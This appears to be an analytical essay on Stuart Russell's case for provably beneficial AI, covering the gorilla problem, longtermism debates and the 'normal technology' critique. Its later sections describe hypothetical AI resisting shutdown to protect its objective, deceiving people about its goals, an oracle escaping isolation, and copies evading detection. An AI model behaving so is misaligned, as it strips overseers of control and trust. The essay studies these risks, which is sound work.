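# Human preferences, the gorilla problem and future generations in Stuart Russell's case for provably beneficial AI

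## The 2019 book, the lectures and the question about future people

Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (2019) is a book for general readers about what would follow if research on artificial intelligence (AI) achieved its oldest goal, machines at least as capable as people. Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-wrote a leading AI textbook with Peter Norvig. He argues that machines that make better decisions than people could take control of the future away from them, and that the problem begins with how engineers define success. His remedy is to build machines that serve human preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are. In 2021 he made the case on radio in the Reith Lectures, the BBC's annual series of talks by a public thinker.

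Many people who worry about advanced AI do so partly for the sake of people who might live thousands or millions of years from now. Russell hardly mentions these future people. Either his argument relies on a premise about them that he has left out, or it never needed one. This affects who has reason to accept his conclusion, because a reader who gives no weight to hypothetical people in the distant future can dismiss an argument that depends on them more easily than one about her own death.

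### From a Dulwich museum to the book

Russell and Norvig ended the first edition of their textbook, in 1995, with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", in which they pointed to good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusion. By the third edition, in 2010, many people had begun to consider that superhuman AI might be bad, but Russell recalls that most of them were outside the field. By 2013 he had decided that the issue belonged in the mainstream and was possibly the most important question facing humanity.

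He tried the idea out in public that November, at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in south London, before an audience made up mostly of retired people with no scientific training. He offered them five candidates for the biggest event in the future of humanity:

1. Everyone dies (an asteroid, a climate catastrophe, a pandemic).
2. Everyone lives forever, because medicine solves ageing.
3. People invent faster-than-light travel and conquer the universe.
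4. A superior alien civilisation pays a visit.
5. People invent superintelligent AI.

Russell picked the last, superintelligent AI, because it could help people avoid physical catastrophes and could deliver eternal life and faster-than-light travel, if those are possible. He compared its arrival to the aliens' arrival, but said that it is much more likely and that people have some say in it. For a later talk he mocked up an email exchange in which the aliens announce that they will land in 30 to 50 years and humanity replies with an out-of-office notice. He ended the Dulwich talk by saying that success in AI would be bigger than anything people had ever done, and that it might also be "the last event in human history."

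Conquest of the universe is on that list, and some other writers on AI risk care about it more than anything else. Russell treated it as a possible reward of success, alongside a cure for ageing. The line about the last event is harder to interpret, because something that ended human history would kill the people alive at the time and also prevent the existence of everyone who might have come after them. Russell did not tell his audience which of these losses he had in mind.

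Five months later, Russell reached a bigger audience with a review of the film *Transcendence*, in which anti-AI activists shoot a Berkeley AI professor, whose uploaded mind then surpasses human abilities and threatens to take over the world. He wrote the review with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, and the *Huffington Post* published it on April 19, 2014. It included the Dulwich sentence about the biggest event in human history. From then on, Russell writes, he was publicly committed to the view that his own field posed a potential risk to his own species.

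The 2019 book has three parts. Chapters 1 to 3 deal with intelligence in people and machines. Chapters 4 to 6 discuss the problems, above all the problem of control, by which Russell means keeping power over machines more powerful than their makers. Chapters 7 to 10 set out his alternative. Russell wrote that superintelligent AI still required several breakthroughs and was quite unlikely in the next few years. He used a story from physics to argue for preparing anyway. On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the most distinguished nuclear physicist of his day, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked to the atom for a source of power was "talking moonshine." Leo Szilard read the report over breakfast in London the next morning, went for a walk, and thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction. One story can't show how likely a breakthrough in AI is, but this one shows that a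 breakthrough can come less than a day after a leading expert dismisses the possibility, so a confident prediction that it won't happen is a poor reason for not preparing.

### The standard model, superintelligence and existential risk

Russell traces the danger to how AI researchers define intelligence. They took the long-standing view that people are intelligent to the extent that their actions are likely to achieve their objectives, and applied it to machines. A machine has no objectives of its own, so people supply one and the machine optimises it. Russell calls this the *standard model*. Control engineers follow the same model when they minimise a cost function, as do statisticians when they minimise an expected loss and economists when they design policies to maximise the welfare of groups.

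The weak point is the objective. The mathematician Norbert Wiener saw this in 1960, after a checkers program had learned to play far better than the man who wrote it. If people can't effectively interfere with a machine once it is running, he wrote, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really desire. Russell's own example is the software that chooses what social media users see, which its designers typically tell to maximise clicks. It can do this by showing people what they already like, but it can get more clicks by making their tastes more predictable. Russell says users with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so nudging people towards such views raises clicks. He goes on to blame these algorithms, with some human help, for the resurgence of fascism. That is a strong claim, and his argument doesn't depend on it. It requires only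 that the software can increase clicks by changing people's minds, which its designers neither asked for nor thought to rule out.

Russell proposes changing two words of the definition, so that machines are *beneficial* to the extent that their actions are likely to achieve *our* objectives. Those objectives are in people and not in the machine, so the machine will be uncertain about them. Russell claims that such a machine will ask permission, accept correction and let people switch it off.

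Superintelligence, in this literature, is AI that makes far better real-world decisions than people do, and not just in one game or task. In *If We Succeed*, an essay that restates the book's case, Russell (2022) warns against picturing machine intelligence as a single rising number. A search engine remembers very well but cannot plan, while a chess program plans very well but cannot remember. So machines will not overtake people at a single moment, and by the time a system is competent at everything, it will almost certainly be far ahead of people in many areas.

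*The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan's essay on how Silicon Valley argues about AI, defines an existential risk as a risk of human extinction or of a greatly curtailed future, such as one under an Orwellian dictatorship. The definition leaves open why such an outcome would be bad. For most people, the death of everyone alive would be reason enough, but the word "curtailed" suggests a comparison with a longer and better future that humanity would otherwise have had.

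### Bostrom's sum

The philosopher Nick Bostrom based his whole argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) on that comparison. He starts from the claim that very advanced technology could sustain a huge population of happy people across the reachable part of the universe. Each year of delay in building it therefore means that lives worth living go unlived. He still concludes that a standard utilitarian (someone who judges actions by the total well-being they produce) should put safety before speed, where safety means the probability that people colonise the universe at all.

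A toy calculation shows why. If the future lasts a billion years and its value accrues evenly, a one-year delay loses a billionth of the total. Reducing the chance of reaching that future by one percentage point loses a hundredth of the total in expectation, as much as a delay of ten million years.

This style of reasoning is so powerful because the populations involved are so large. The philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist turned critic, reports one of Bostrom's estimates in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, that the future could contain at least 10^58 people living as digital minds inside computers. If that number is right, cutting the risk of extinction by one part in 10^48 has an expected gain of 10^10 lives, more than the eight billion or so people now on Earth. Almost any improvement in the odds of survival, however slight, then outweighs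 almost anything one could do for people alive today.

*Longtermism* is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority, because so many people could live in it. It has stronger and weaker forms. Brennan's version makes long-term effects one of the most important considerations in ethics, while Torres describes longtermists as wanting the existence and lives of future people to be the top global priority. According to Brennan, philosophers in longtermist circles generally regard arguments from tiny probabilities and enormous payoffs as paradoxes to be solved, rather than simply accepting them.

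### Why anyone asks this of Russell

The suspicion that arguments about AI risk covertly depend on Bostrom's sum comes in good part from Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. In 2024 the online journal *First Monday* published their paper on what they call the TESCREAL bundle, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These movements overlap, and most of them look forward to a humanity transformed by technology. Gebru and Torres ask why so many companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with abilities in all areas. According to the summary on *The TESCREAL Bundle* page of DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they answer that the values behind much of this effort have their roots in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition, and that many of the eugenicists'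 prejudices survive in the movement. They also argue that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps its members escape accountability for harm to marginalised groups.

Gebru and Torres argue from the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting about money and connections, and histories of eugenics. Jaiswal (2025), in a summary also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, reports that they hold these ideologies responsible for driving the race to AGI but concede, in a point hostile readers tend to skip, that not everyone who wants to build AGI subscribes to them.

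Torres says that longtermists pioneered AI safety research because a safe AGI would make those enormous future populations far more likely to exist. Within the longtermist framework, the worst thing about an AI catastrophe would be that trillions of people would never be born, rather than that eight billion would die. If the field reasons this way, Russell's book about humanity losing control to machines might look like longtermism with its main premise left unstated.

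Brennan replies that the fear of AI rests on beliefs about facts. Someone who thinks AI might drive humanity extinct within 30 years will worry about AI, someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it." Brennan points out that people who worry about AI generally expect dangerous systems well before 2100, so they don't need to appeal to the distant future to show that the subject is urgent. This seems right about anyone who thinks the danger is both near and likely, but it overlooks people who think the chance is tiny and work on it anyway, because their reasons are almost entirely philosophical.

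History helps Russell a little, because the warnings from Alan Turing and Wiener predate the bundle, which Torres dates from the late 1980s. Turing told an audience in Manchester in 1951 that at some stage people should expect the machines to take control, and Wiener's warning followed in 1960. But an argument's origin doesn't determine whether it depends on longtermism. LongtermIst donors can fund an argument that holds without longtermism, and someone who has never heard the word can make an argument that relies on its premise.

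### Taking the premise away

People often mix two ideas when they talk about posterity. The *future-generations premise* is that people who will or could live later count for their own sake, whether or not anyone alive cares about them. *Concern for descendants* is a preference of living people, such as a woman's wish that her grandchildren inherit a free country or a man's wish that his language outlive him. If everybody now alive stopped caring about posterity tomorrow, concern for descendants would disappear, but that would not change whether the future-generations premise is true. When Russell writes in his preface that machines should remain beneficial to humans "forever," either idea would explain the word.

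The phrase "will or could" also groups people who will exist with people who only could. Brennan observes that common-sense views about climate change already give weight to people who do not exist yet, since they will bear most of the damage. That is true, but those people are going to exist, whereas after an extinction there would be nobody left to suffer the loss. Bostrom's sum counts the missing generations as a loss in their own right, which requires the stronger claim that it is bad for possible people never to live. Many people who would gladly pay more for petrol to spare their successors a flood would not accept that claim.

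An argument depends on the future-generations premise if its conclusion no longer follows when that premise is removed and everything else is kept, including whatever concern people in fact have for their descendants. *Astronomical Waste* clearly depends on the premise. Without future people there is no waste, and an elderly person hoping for a cure for ageing might reasonably prefer speed to caution. An author can believe the premise and find it moving even if the argument's conclusion doesn't require it.

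Russell's case could need the premise at three separate places, and passing at one of them says nothing about the others.

The claim that the danger exists does not depend on the moral standing of future people, which has no bearing on whether a capable machine with a badly chosen objective would resist its makers. The exception would be a slow decline that no living person minds and that only later people would have cause to regret. Calling that decline a danger may require giving those later people moral weight.

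Another is the claim that the danger matters enough to act on. Whether this claim requires counting future people depends largely on how probable and how distant the danger is. If machines have a one in a hundred chance of killing everyone within 30 years, the expected toll among the eight billion people now alive is 80 million deaths. At one chance in a billion, the expected toll is eight, and the case for a large research programme would have to count future lives too. If the danger is two centuries away, it will kill no one now living, whatever its probability. The conclusion also has to stay fixed, because "society should spend more on this" needs much weaker premises than "nothing matters more than this."

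The last question is what the machine should do once somebody has built it. Russell wants it to pursue our objectives, which he says on page 11 of the book are found "in us (all eight billion of us, in all our glorious variety)." Those eight billion are the people now alive. Such a machine might have to weigh a plan that would please all of them but leave a ruined planet to people born after 2150. It would have a reason to refuse if living people cared about that outcome. Otherwise, only the future-generations premise could supply one.

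## The gorilla problem as an argument about power

Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas produced, by accident, the lineage that led to humans. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but people decide whether the gorillas' forests survive. On page 132 of *Human Compatible*, Russell writes that gorillas have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow." He doesn't want people to end up in the same position with machines. He defines the *gorilla problem* as whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world that contains "machines with substantially greater intelligence."

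Humans have supremacy if nothing else on Earth can overrule them, and autonomy if they govern themselves. A small country next to an empire can have autonomy without supremacy, as long as the empire leaves it alone. Gorillas have neither. A gorilla in a well-run national park is safe because people decided to protect it, and they could decide otherwise next year. Extinction is only one of the outcomes people could choose for gorillas, so the gorilla problem covers more than the risk of human extinction.

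### From gorillas to machines

Russell makes the comparison in a single paragraph and never sets it out formally. As a list of premises with a conclusion, it would look like this:

1. Humans determine what happens to gorillas, and gorillas don't determine what happens to humans.
2. Humans can do this because they are more intelligent than gorillas.
3. Machines may become substantially more intelligent than humans.
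4. When one party is much more intelligent than another, the less intelligent party keeps only what the other allows.
5. So humans may come to keep only what machines allow.

Russell asserts without argument that people control other species because of their intelligence, and most readers will agree. The general rule that more intelligent parties control less intelligent ones is less secure. In the next chapter he adds chimpanzees, whales and dolphins to the gorillas, but people are the more intelligent party every time, so all the evidence for the rule comes from one dominant species. Something else peculiar to humans, such as their hands or their talent for living in large groups, might explain much of what Russell attributes to intelligence.

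### Butler's ages and Turing's millennium

The earliest version of this worry that Russell knows of dates from 1847, when Richard Thornton, editor of the religious journal *Primitive Expounder*, railed against mechanical calculators. Thornton, whose warning few people noticed, wondered whether such machines might one day plan how to fix their own defects and then produce ideas that no mortal could follow.

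Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that has banned machinery after a civil war between machinists and anti-machinists. Its section "The Book of the Machines" presents the arguments on both sides. The anti-machinists expect people to become "the inferior race" and to be to machines what farm animals are to people. This is the gorilla comparison with farm animals in place of gorillas. The narrator records only one serious answer, that machines are extra limbs of the human body.

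Butler's anti-machinist supposes that conscious beings have existed for some twenty million years and asks whether the world might last twenty million more. He expects the loss of control to be so gradual that nobody notices it. To prevent it, he wants his readers to accept the "much present suffering" that giving up machinery would cause. He writes that "ourselves" would be superseded, but the people who gave up their machines would be dead long before that happened, so he is asking the living to suffer for people not yet born. This early version of the argument therefore depends on posterity, whether through concern for descendants or through the future-generations premise.

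In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*, Turing (1951) predicted that machines would at some stage take control, and he mentioned *Erewhon*. In another BBC talk that year, he imagined people keeping the machines subservient, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments," and said that as a species they should still feel greatly humbled. Those people would no longer be the cleverest things on Earth, but they would keep their supremacy and autonomy because they could switch the machines off.

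Russell quotes that second talk with two cuts. One removes a comparison much like his own, in which Turing remarked that the pig or the rat might also supersede people, but that nobody worries about it because it would take several million years. The other removes Turing's statement that the danger from machines, if it came at all, would almost certainly come "within the next millennium," and that it was "remote but not astronomically remote." The cuts don't distort his meaning, but a reader of the shortened quotation wouldn't know that he was thinking on that time scale. A danger that may arrive at any time in the next thousand years is mostly a danger to the listeners' descendants.

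Scholars disagree about how serious Turing was. Jack Copeland, who edited the talks, called the vision of machines in control "comic-strip stuff," while others read it as satire aimed at intellectuals who feared for their standing. The disagreement matters little here, because Turing's authority doesn't make the comparison any stronger.

### Whether intelligence turns into power

Some AI researchers deny that superior machines would be dangerous. Russell answers them in chapter 6 of the book and in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article for *IEEE Spectrum* based on one of the book's chapters. One researcher, whom he does not name, pointed out that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. Another said that horses have superhuman strength and nobody asks for proof that they are safe. Russell replies that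 neither skill at arithmetic nor strength gives anything the ability to take over the world.

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, made a better objection. He argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for strings of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, it would then be meaningless to call humans smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because humans let them.

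These replies work, but they leave "intelligence" meaning something like "whatever it is that gives people their hold over chimpanzees." In that sense, of course intelligence gives people control over gorillas, but the premise about machines becomes doubtful. A machine might become much better than people at the things researchers know how to test, yet gain no more of whatever has put gorillas at people's mercy.

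Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, press this doubt in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal without becoming rivals to humanity, and complain that utopians and pessimists alike treat AI as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). Russell is vulnerable to this complaint because he begins chapter 6 with a sentence from *The Economist* about bringing a second intelligent species onto Earth.

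Narayanan and Kapoor split intelligence into capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is the ability to change one's environment. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* describes a diagram in which they show two versions of the route from capability to loss of control. The essay explains that people who fear superintelligence assume a more capable system will become more powerful, so they concentrate on controlling the system. Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions and regulators can intervene between capability and power. In their September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they describe a long causal chain between a gain in capability and any effect on society. The Carnegie Endowment reports Kapoor as saying that even capable systems need human and institutional choices before they can wield power. He also doubts that current systems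 are on course for general intelligence, but the point about power doesn't depend on that.

Gorillas never decided how much power to give early humans, but people do decide whether to give a machine a bank account or put it in charge of a power station. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to go on making such decisions. According to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary of their forecast, control will stay mainly with people and organisations, and more and more of people's work will consist of controlling AI.

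For most of the time that humans have existed, they had no great power over other apes. They gained it through farming, writing and industry, which they built up over thousands of years without any obvious improvement in their brains, so intelligence alone is not enough to give a species power. Still, gorillas had the same thousands of years and built none of these things, and a machine that learns from human writing doesn't have to start from nothing. This history is a good reason to doubt that a single brilliant machine would take over the world by thinking, but a weaker reason to doubt that many machines could take over if they worked together and already had the knowledge people have built up.

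The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor starts from those numbers and appears in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion headed *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. One contributor expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways," with no single AI outthinking humanity. Another asks readers to imagine a model a thousand times more capable than people, with goals of its own, running as thousands of nearly identical copies. The copies might well find ways to pursue their goals that people would struggle to prevent or even detect. The contributor admits that these terms are ill-defined, and the reply assumes that the machines' goals differ from people's, which needs its own explanation. But copying would give machines the numbers that a lone genius lacks, and numbers matter because people get much of their power from organisation. Anyone with enough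 computing power can copy a machine.

Capability may also lead to power without a struggle. On page 130 Russell describes how airlines handed work to computers. Computers first helped draw up flight schedules, then took over crew allocation, seat booking and routine maintenance, and are now taking over the job of rerouting planes and rebooking passengers when something goes wrong. As Narayanan and Kapoor would insist, airlines had to choose each of these steps, but they kept choosing the same way because each step was profitable. People hand power to machines through the same choices that are supposed to prevent it. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's impact, but grants that human organisations slow the spread of new systems, especially where safety is at stake. The gorilla analogy can't show how long they will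 keep doing so, because that depends on companies and governments.

Butler's machinists had another answer, that machines are extensions of the people who use them. If so, the fair comparison is between a machine and a person equipped with machines, and that person might be able to compete. This works as long as the person adds something. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that when machines replaced muscle power, people relied on brain power instead, and it isn't clear what they would fall back on once machines replace that too. In Russell's present-day example, a worker in an online-shopping warehouse gets more done than her predecessors because robots bring the bins to her, but algorithms decide where she stands and which items she picks. The company uses the machines, and she has little control over them.

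The most important difference is that gorillas didn't design humans. Their ancestors had no say in what humans would want, whereas engineers have at least some say in what machines will pursue. The rule that the less intelligent party keeps only what the more intelligent one allows is much less frightening if the more intelligent party shares the other's aims. Russell relies on this when he writes (p. 155) that solving the King Midas problem, in which people get exactly the objective they stated and find that it isn't what they wanted, would also solve the gorilla problem, because the machines would never come into conflict with people. So the comparison shows at most what to expect from machines whose aims nobody has got right, not that superior machines must subjugate humanity. Even if the machines meant well, people would depend on their goodwill, and whether that is compatible with autonomy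 is a harder question.

### Whether the losers are individuals or a species

In Russell's gorilla story, taken literally, the apes who gave rise to the human lineage ten million years ago lost nothing by it, and neither did their offspring for a very long time. Only their remote descendants live at people's mercy. If AI followed the same pattern, its inventors would be fine and people in the distant future would suffer.

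But the argument doesn't depend on that part of the story. Its premises compare two parties that exist at the same time, and they apply to whoever is alive when machines surpass humans. If that happens in 2050, many of the people who lose control of their lives will be people alive today, and we can explain why they should mind without mentioning the unborn. If it happens in 2350, everyone affected is still unborn. Whether the argument is about later generations therefore depends on the date, not on the word "species".

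A species lasts only if new members replace the old ones, so when Russell writes that the gorilla species has no future of its own, he is also describing gorillas who don't exist yet. But he argues that this is bad by asking how the gorillas feel about it. If they could tell us about their species' situation, he writes, the consensus would be "very negative indeed," and he adds that "we do not want" to be in a similar one. Both the gorillas he imagines asking and the people he calls "we" are already alive. Their objection covers the fate of those who come after them, but as a concern the living have for their descendants, so someone who thinks that unborn gorillas have no claims at all could accept every sentence of the passage.

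An example on page 139 is harder to handle in this way. Russell imagines a machine whose objective is to reduce energy use, and which might do so by persuading people to have fewer children until nobody is left. The machine kills no one and forces no one, though the living can complain that it manipulated them to serve its own objective. Objecting to the extinction itself is harder. Normally one could object on behalf of living people who want humanity to continue, but here the machine has persuaded them not to want that. One could appeal to what they wanted before the machine started. Otherwise the objection has to be either that the people who were never born mattered for their own sake, or that the human species is worth preserving in itself, as someone might mourn the last gorilla without thinking that unborn gorillas had lost anything.

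Russell comes close to this when he discusses people who would hand the future over to machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec looked forward to a cyberspace full of "unhuman superminds" whose affairs would be as far above human concerns as ours are above those of bacteria. Russell calls this a mistake. On page 144 he writes that if there are no humans, and no other conscious beings whose experience matters to us, then "there is nothing of value occurring." That gives people a reason not to take comfort in being succeeded by machines. This claim is weaker than Bostrom's claim that every unlived happy life is a loss, because a world can contain nothing of value without anyone having been deprived. It also leaves the judgment to "us," the people who exist now and care about some kinds of experience more than others.

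### Why Russell rejected a ban in 2019

If intelligence might bring power, and if power over humanity might end badly, the obvious response is to stop building intelligent machines. The Erewhonians destroyed theirs. In Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, humanity has barely survived a war with thinking machines and lives under a commandment never to make a machine in the likeness of a human mind. Russell thinks these people reasoned correctly from what they knew. On page 135 he concedes that superior machines make people uneasy and that it is logically possible for them to subjugate or eliminate humanity. If we knew nothing more than that, he writes, the only plausible response at present would be to ban the development and deployment of general-purpose, human-level AI.

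Russell recoils from the idea of banning research on human-level AI, partly because, as a researcher, it irritates him to be told what he may think about. He also argues that a ban wouldn't work. He estimates that human-level AI would be worth thousands of trillions of dollars, so the companies and governments pursuing it will ignore a philosopher's vague objections. The research would also be hard to ban because progress happens largely on whiteboards, and nobody knows in advance which equations to forbid. Even harmless-looking work on games or medical diagnosis often produces general techniques. He concludes, "If the gorilla problem can be solved only in this way ..."

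Most of this argument is a prediction about what people will do. Russell doesn't show that a ban would be wrong if people could be brought to accept one. He does express regret over losing a chance to improve the human condition, and people alive today can share that regret, whereas even a long delay would matter little in Bostrom's calculation.

The whiteboard argument also has a gap. Nobody can police an equation, but people need chips to run a large AI system and more chips to run more copies, and an inspector can find a building full of them.

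Russell describes a precedent that counts against his own argument. After meetings at Asilomar in California in 1973 and 1975, biologists first suspended and then regulated experiments that spliced genes from one organism into another. The resulting rules came to include a ban on US government funding for changes to the human genome that children would inherit, and more than fifty countries went on to prohibit such changes by law. Late in 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in China, said that he had altered the genes of three embryos and that at least two had since been born. People in many countries protested. Russell still judges the ban almost completely successful, and notes that it didn't drive the research underground. He calls the lesson for AI mixed, because altering a genome is an easily identified procedure in a field that governments already supervise closely, and because nobody had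 yet proposed a plausible rule for curtailing AI research. Although the altered genes would pass to later generations, he uses the case only to ask whether a ban can hold, and doesn't discuss what the living owe those generations.

On page 159 Russell writes that a focus on the gorilla problem leads the two sides in *Erewhon* into a false choice. The machinists thought the danger was slight, the anti-machinists thought only destroying every machine would remove it, and nobody worked on keeping control of the machines. The gorilla comparison encourages this because it gives people a reason to be afraid without showing what would go wrong, and an engineer can't repair a fault that nobody has identified. He therefore asks why making better AI might be bad, and answers that people give machines the wrong objectives.

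## Why a machine with the wrong objective would resist correction

By 1960, Norbert Wiener had concluded that people can't define their true purposes correctly and completely. Russell calls this the *King Midas problem* (p. 137). Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. His food, drink and family turned to gold too, and he starved. Wiener preferred Goethe's tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, who orders a broom to fetch water but doesn't say how much and doesn't know how to make it stop.

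Stories like these are thousands of years old, and badly stated purposes have not yet destroyed the world. Wiener gave the reason in *God and Golem* (1964): "human impotence has shielded us from the full destructive impact of human folly." A very capable machine would remove that protection. People might still recover if they could notice the mistake and change the objective, so Russell also has to explain why the machine wouldn't let them.

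### What the objective leaves out

Russell imagines people asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, because someone dies of it every 3.5 seconds (p. 138). The system reads the entire biomedical literature within hours and comes up with millions of untested compounds. The fastest way to test them is on people who have tumours, so within weeks it has given several kinds of tumour to everyone alive. Another machine, asked to reverse ocean acidification, develops a catalyst that works very well but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and people slowly suffocate.

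Both machines do what people asked, but they harm something people care about and forgot to mention. The machine's best plan will often push such a thing to "an extreme value" (p. 140). For example, suppose a machine has 100 units of money to divide between cancer research and everything else people value, but its objective counts only the research. Each unit moved to research raises the score, so the best plan puts all 100 there and leaves nothing for anything else. A person dividing the same money would stop much sooner, because at some point she would rather fund schools than another laboratory.

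A machine harms what its objective leaves out only when doing so helps it achieve that objective. A chess program's objective leaves out the oceans, but the program doesn't harm them because nothing it could do to them would help it win. The same omission becomes more dangerous as a machine gains more ways to act on the world.

A wrong objective can sometimes be fixed by adding whatever was missing. In Russell's example, a passenger tells her self-driving car to reach the airport as fast as possible, and it drives at 180 miles an hour. She tells it to obey the speed limit, and it swerves through traffic to stay at the maximum. After enough corrections, it drives roughly like a skilled person in a bit of a hurry. Engineers can correct cars this way because they can use simulators and put professional drivers behind the wheel, and because one car can do only local damage. For a superintelligent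 system with global reach, Russell writes, there are "no simulators and no do-overs."

That assumes the system gets its global reach before people have had much practice with it. If people extend its reach gradually, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, they will have many chances to discover what they left out of its objective while the damage is still small. But they can fix those omissions only if the machine lets them change the objective.

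An objective could leave out people not yet born as easily as it leaves out the air. In these examples, though, the people with the tumours and the people who can't breathe are already alive when the machine acts, so the examples don't depend on leaving out future generations.

### Why the machine would guard its off switch

Russell's best-known line on the subject is "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" (p. 141). A sufficiently intelligent machine with the objective of fetching coffee will understand that it will fail if someone switches it off on the way. Disabling its off switch makes success more likely, so it has a reason to do so.

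Suppose the machine is certain to deliver the coffee unless somebody turns it off first, and it estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance of that. Disabling the switch raises its chance of success from 99.9 to 100 per cent. A human waiter wouldn't restrain a customer for such a small gain, because he cares about things besides coffee. The machine's objective includes only delivering the coffee, so it has no reason to forgo even a tiny gain.

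A machine can resist being switched off without having been given a fear of death, because staying on helps it achieve almost any goal it has. Staying on is therefore an *instrumental goal*, an idea Russell credits to Stephen Omohundro, who wrote about it in 2008. Isaac Asimov's fictional Third Law of Robotics requires a robot to protect its own existence, and Russell calls that law completely unnecessary. *If We Succeed* adds that the argument doesn't depend on a machine suddenly developing objectives of its own.

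Money, computing power, better algorithms and knowledge are also instrumental goals. In *Transcendence*, the uploaded professor copies himself onto millions of computers so that nobody can switch him off, then quickly makes a lot of money on the stock market to pay for his expansion. He ultimately seems to want to get his body back and rejoin his wife. Russell remarks in a note that this aim hardly matters, since the instrumental goals would be the same whatever it was (p. 311).

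He goes on to say that such a machine will acquire resources without limit, and that this seems to make conflict with humans inevitable (p. 142). This claim is too general, because how much a machine would try to take depends on its objective and on the effort and risk of taking more. A machine calculating the digits of pi never finishes and can always use another computer. A machine that has to deliver one cup of coffee has little use for a second power station, although having one might make it slightly more certain that the cup arrived.

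A machine with the wrong objective has reason to resist correction only when it is likely to succeed. If a weak machine tries to stop its owners from switching it off, it will probably fail, and they will then switch it off for good, so it serves its objective better by obeying. Russell adds that the best plan might include deceiving people into thinking that they gave the machine a reasonable objective, until it has had time to achieve the real one (p. 172). This would not require malice or consciousness, but it would make obedience hard to interpret, because a machine that understands its position and is too weak to win will obey people whether its objective is right or wrong.

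One proposal is to build a machine that can only answer questions (an *Oracle AI*) and cut it off from the rest of the world. But if its objective is to give accurate answers in reasonable time, it has a reason to break out and find more computers. It also has a reason to control the people asking, so that they ask only easy questions (p. 162). Russell still thinks an oracle would be easier to control than a machine that acts for itself. At a workshop in Berkeley in 2018, he and his colleagues discussed what they would do if they knew superintelligence was less than ten years away. He said he would persuade developers to build an oracle first, and would work on making it safe.

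All of this reasoning applies to a machine that has a definite objective, plans ahead, and knows that people can switch it off. The conclusion no longer follows if any one of these conditions is missing, and Russell's remedy is to remove the definite objective.

### What an intelligence explosion would add

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good published a paper about an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, it could design a machine better than itself, leading to an *intelligence explosion*. He called this machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." Russell observes that people who quote the passage usually leave out Good's caveats (p. 143). He adds that the machine probably would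 improve itself, because better hardware and software help with nearly any objective.

Russell doesn't claim that an intelligence explosion will happen, since each improvement might make the next one harder. If a 16 per cent improvement in intelligence lets the machine make an 8 per cent improvement, which lets it make a 4 per cent one, and so on, the process levels off about 36 per cent above where it began (p. 312).

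An intelligence explosion would mainly reduce the time people have to solve the problem of control. In what Bostrom calls a hard takeoff, the machine's intelligence increases astronomically within days or weeks, and anyone who hasn't already solved the problem will have no chance to do so. But the coffee argument doesn't depend on self-improvement. A machine whose intelligence stayed the same for 20 years would have the same reason to protect its off switch, and it would only have to be better at protecting the switch than people are at reaching it. Without an explosion, people would have more time to notice the problem and try repairs, so someone who thinks an explosion unlikely has reason to be more hopeful than Good was, but not to reject the argument.

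### What social media feeds show

Russell believes that a crude version of this has already happened. He claims that click-maximising feeds made users more extreme, and so easier to predict (pp. 8–9). This is both a proposed mechanism and a claim about what happened, and the mechanism is plausible enough. He later points out that a machine can change people's minds much more easily than it can bribe or threaten them, because it is in contact with them for hours every day (p. 139). It doesn't have to understand people to do this, and the algorithms he has in mind have no meaningful representation of human beings.

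Russell narrows this claim considerably in an endnote (p. 299). Simple software that learns from past clicks to predict the next one may not have this effect, unless the company also tests several versions against one another, as online marketers commonly do. Software that learns by trial and error will have the effect, he writes, if it takes account of the user's state or history. The claim may therefore hold for some companies' feeds but not others. He cites no measurement showing that users became more predictable, or that this increased any feed's clicks.

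Researchers have since tested whether feeds change people's politics. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*) paid active American users of X, formerly Twitter, to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Some were assigned the platform's algorithmic feed, which selects and orders posts for each user, and others a chronological feed, which shows the latest posts from accounts the user follows. About three quarters of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the experiment switched it on for some people and off for others.

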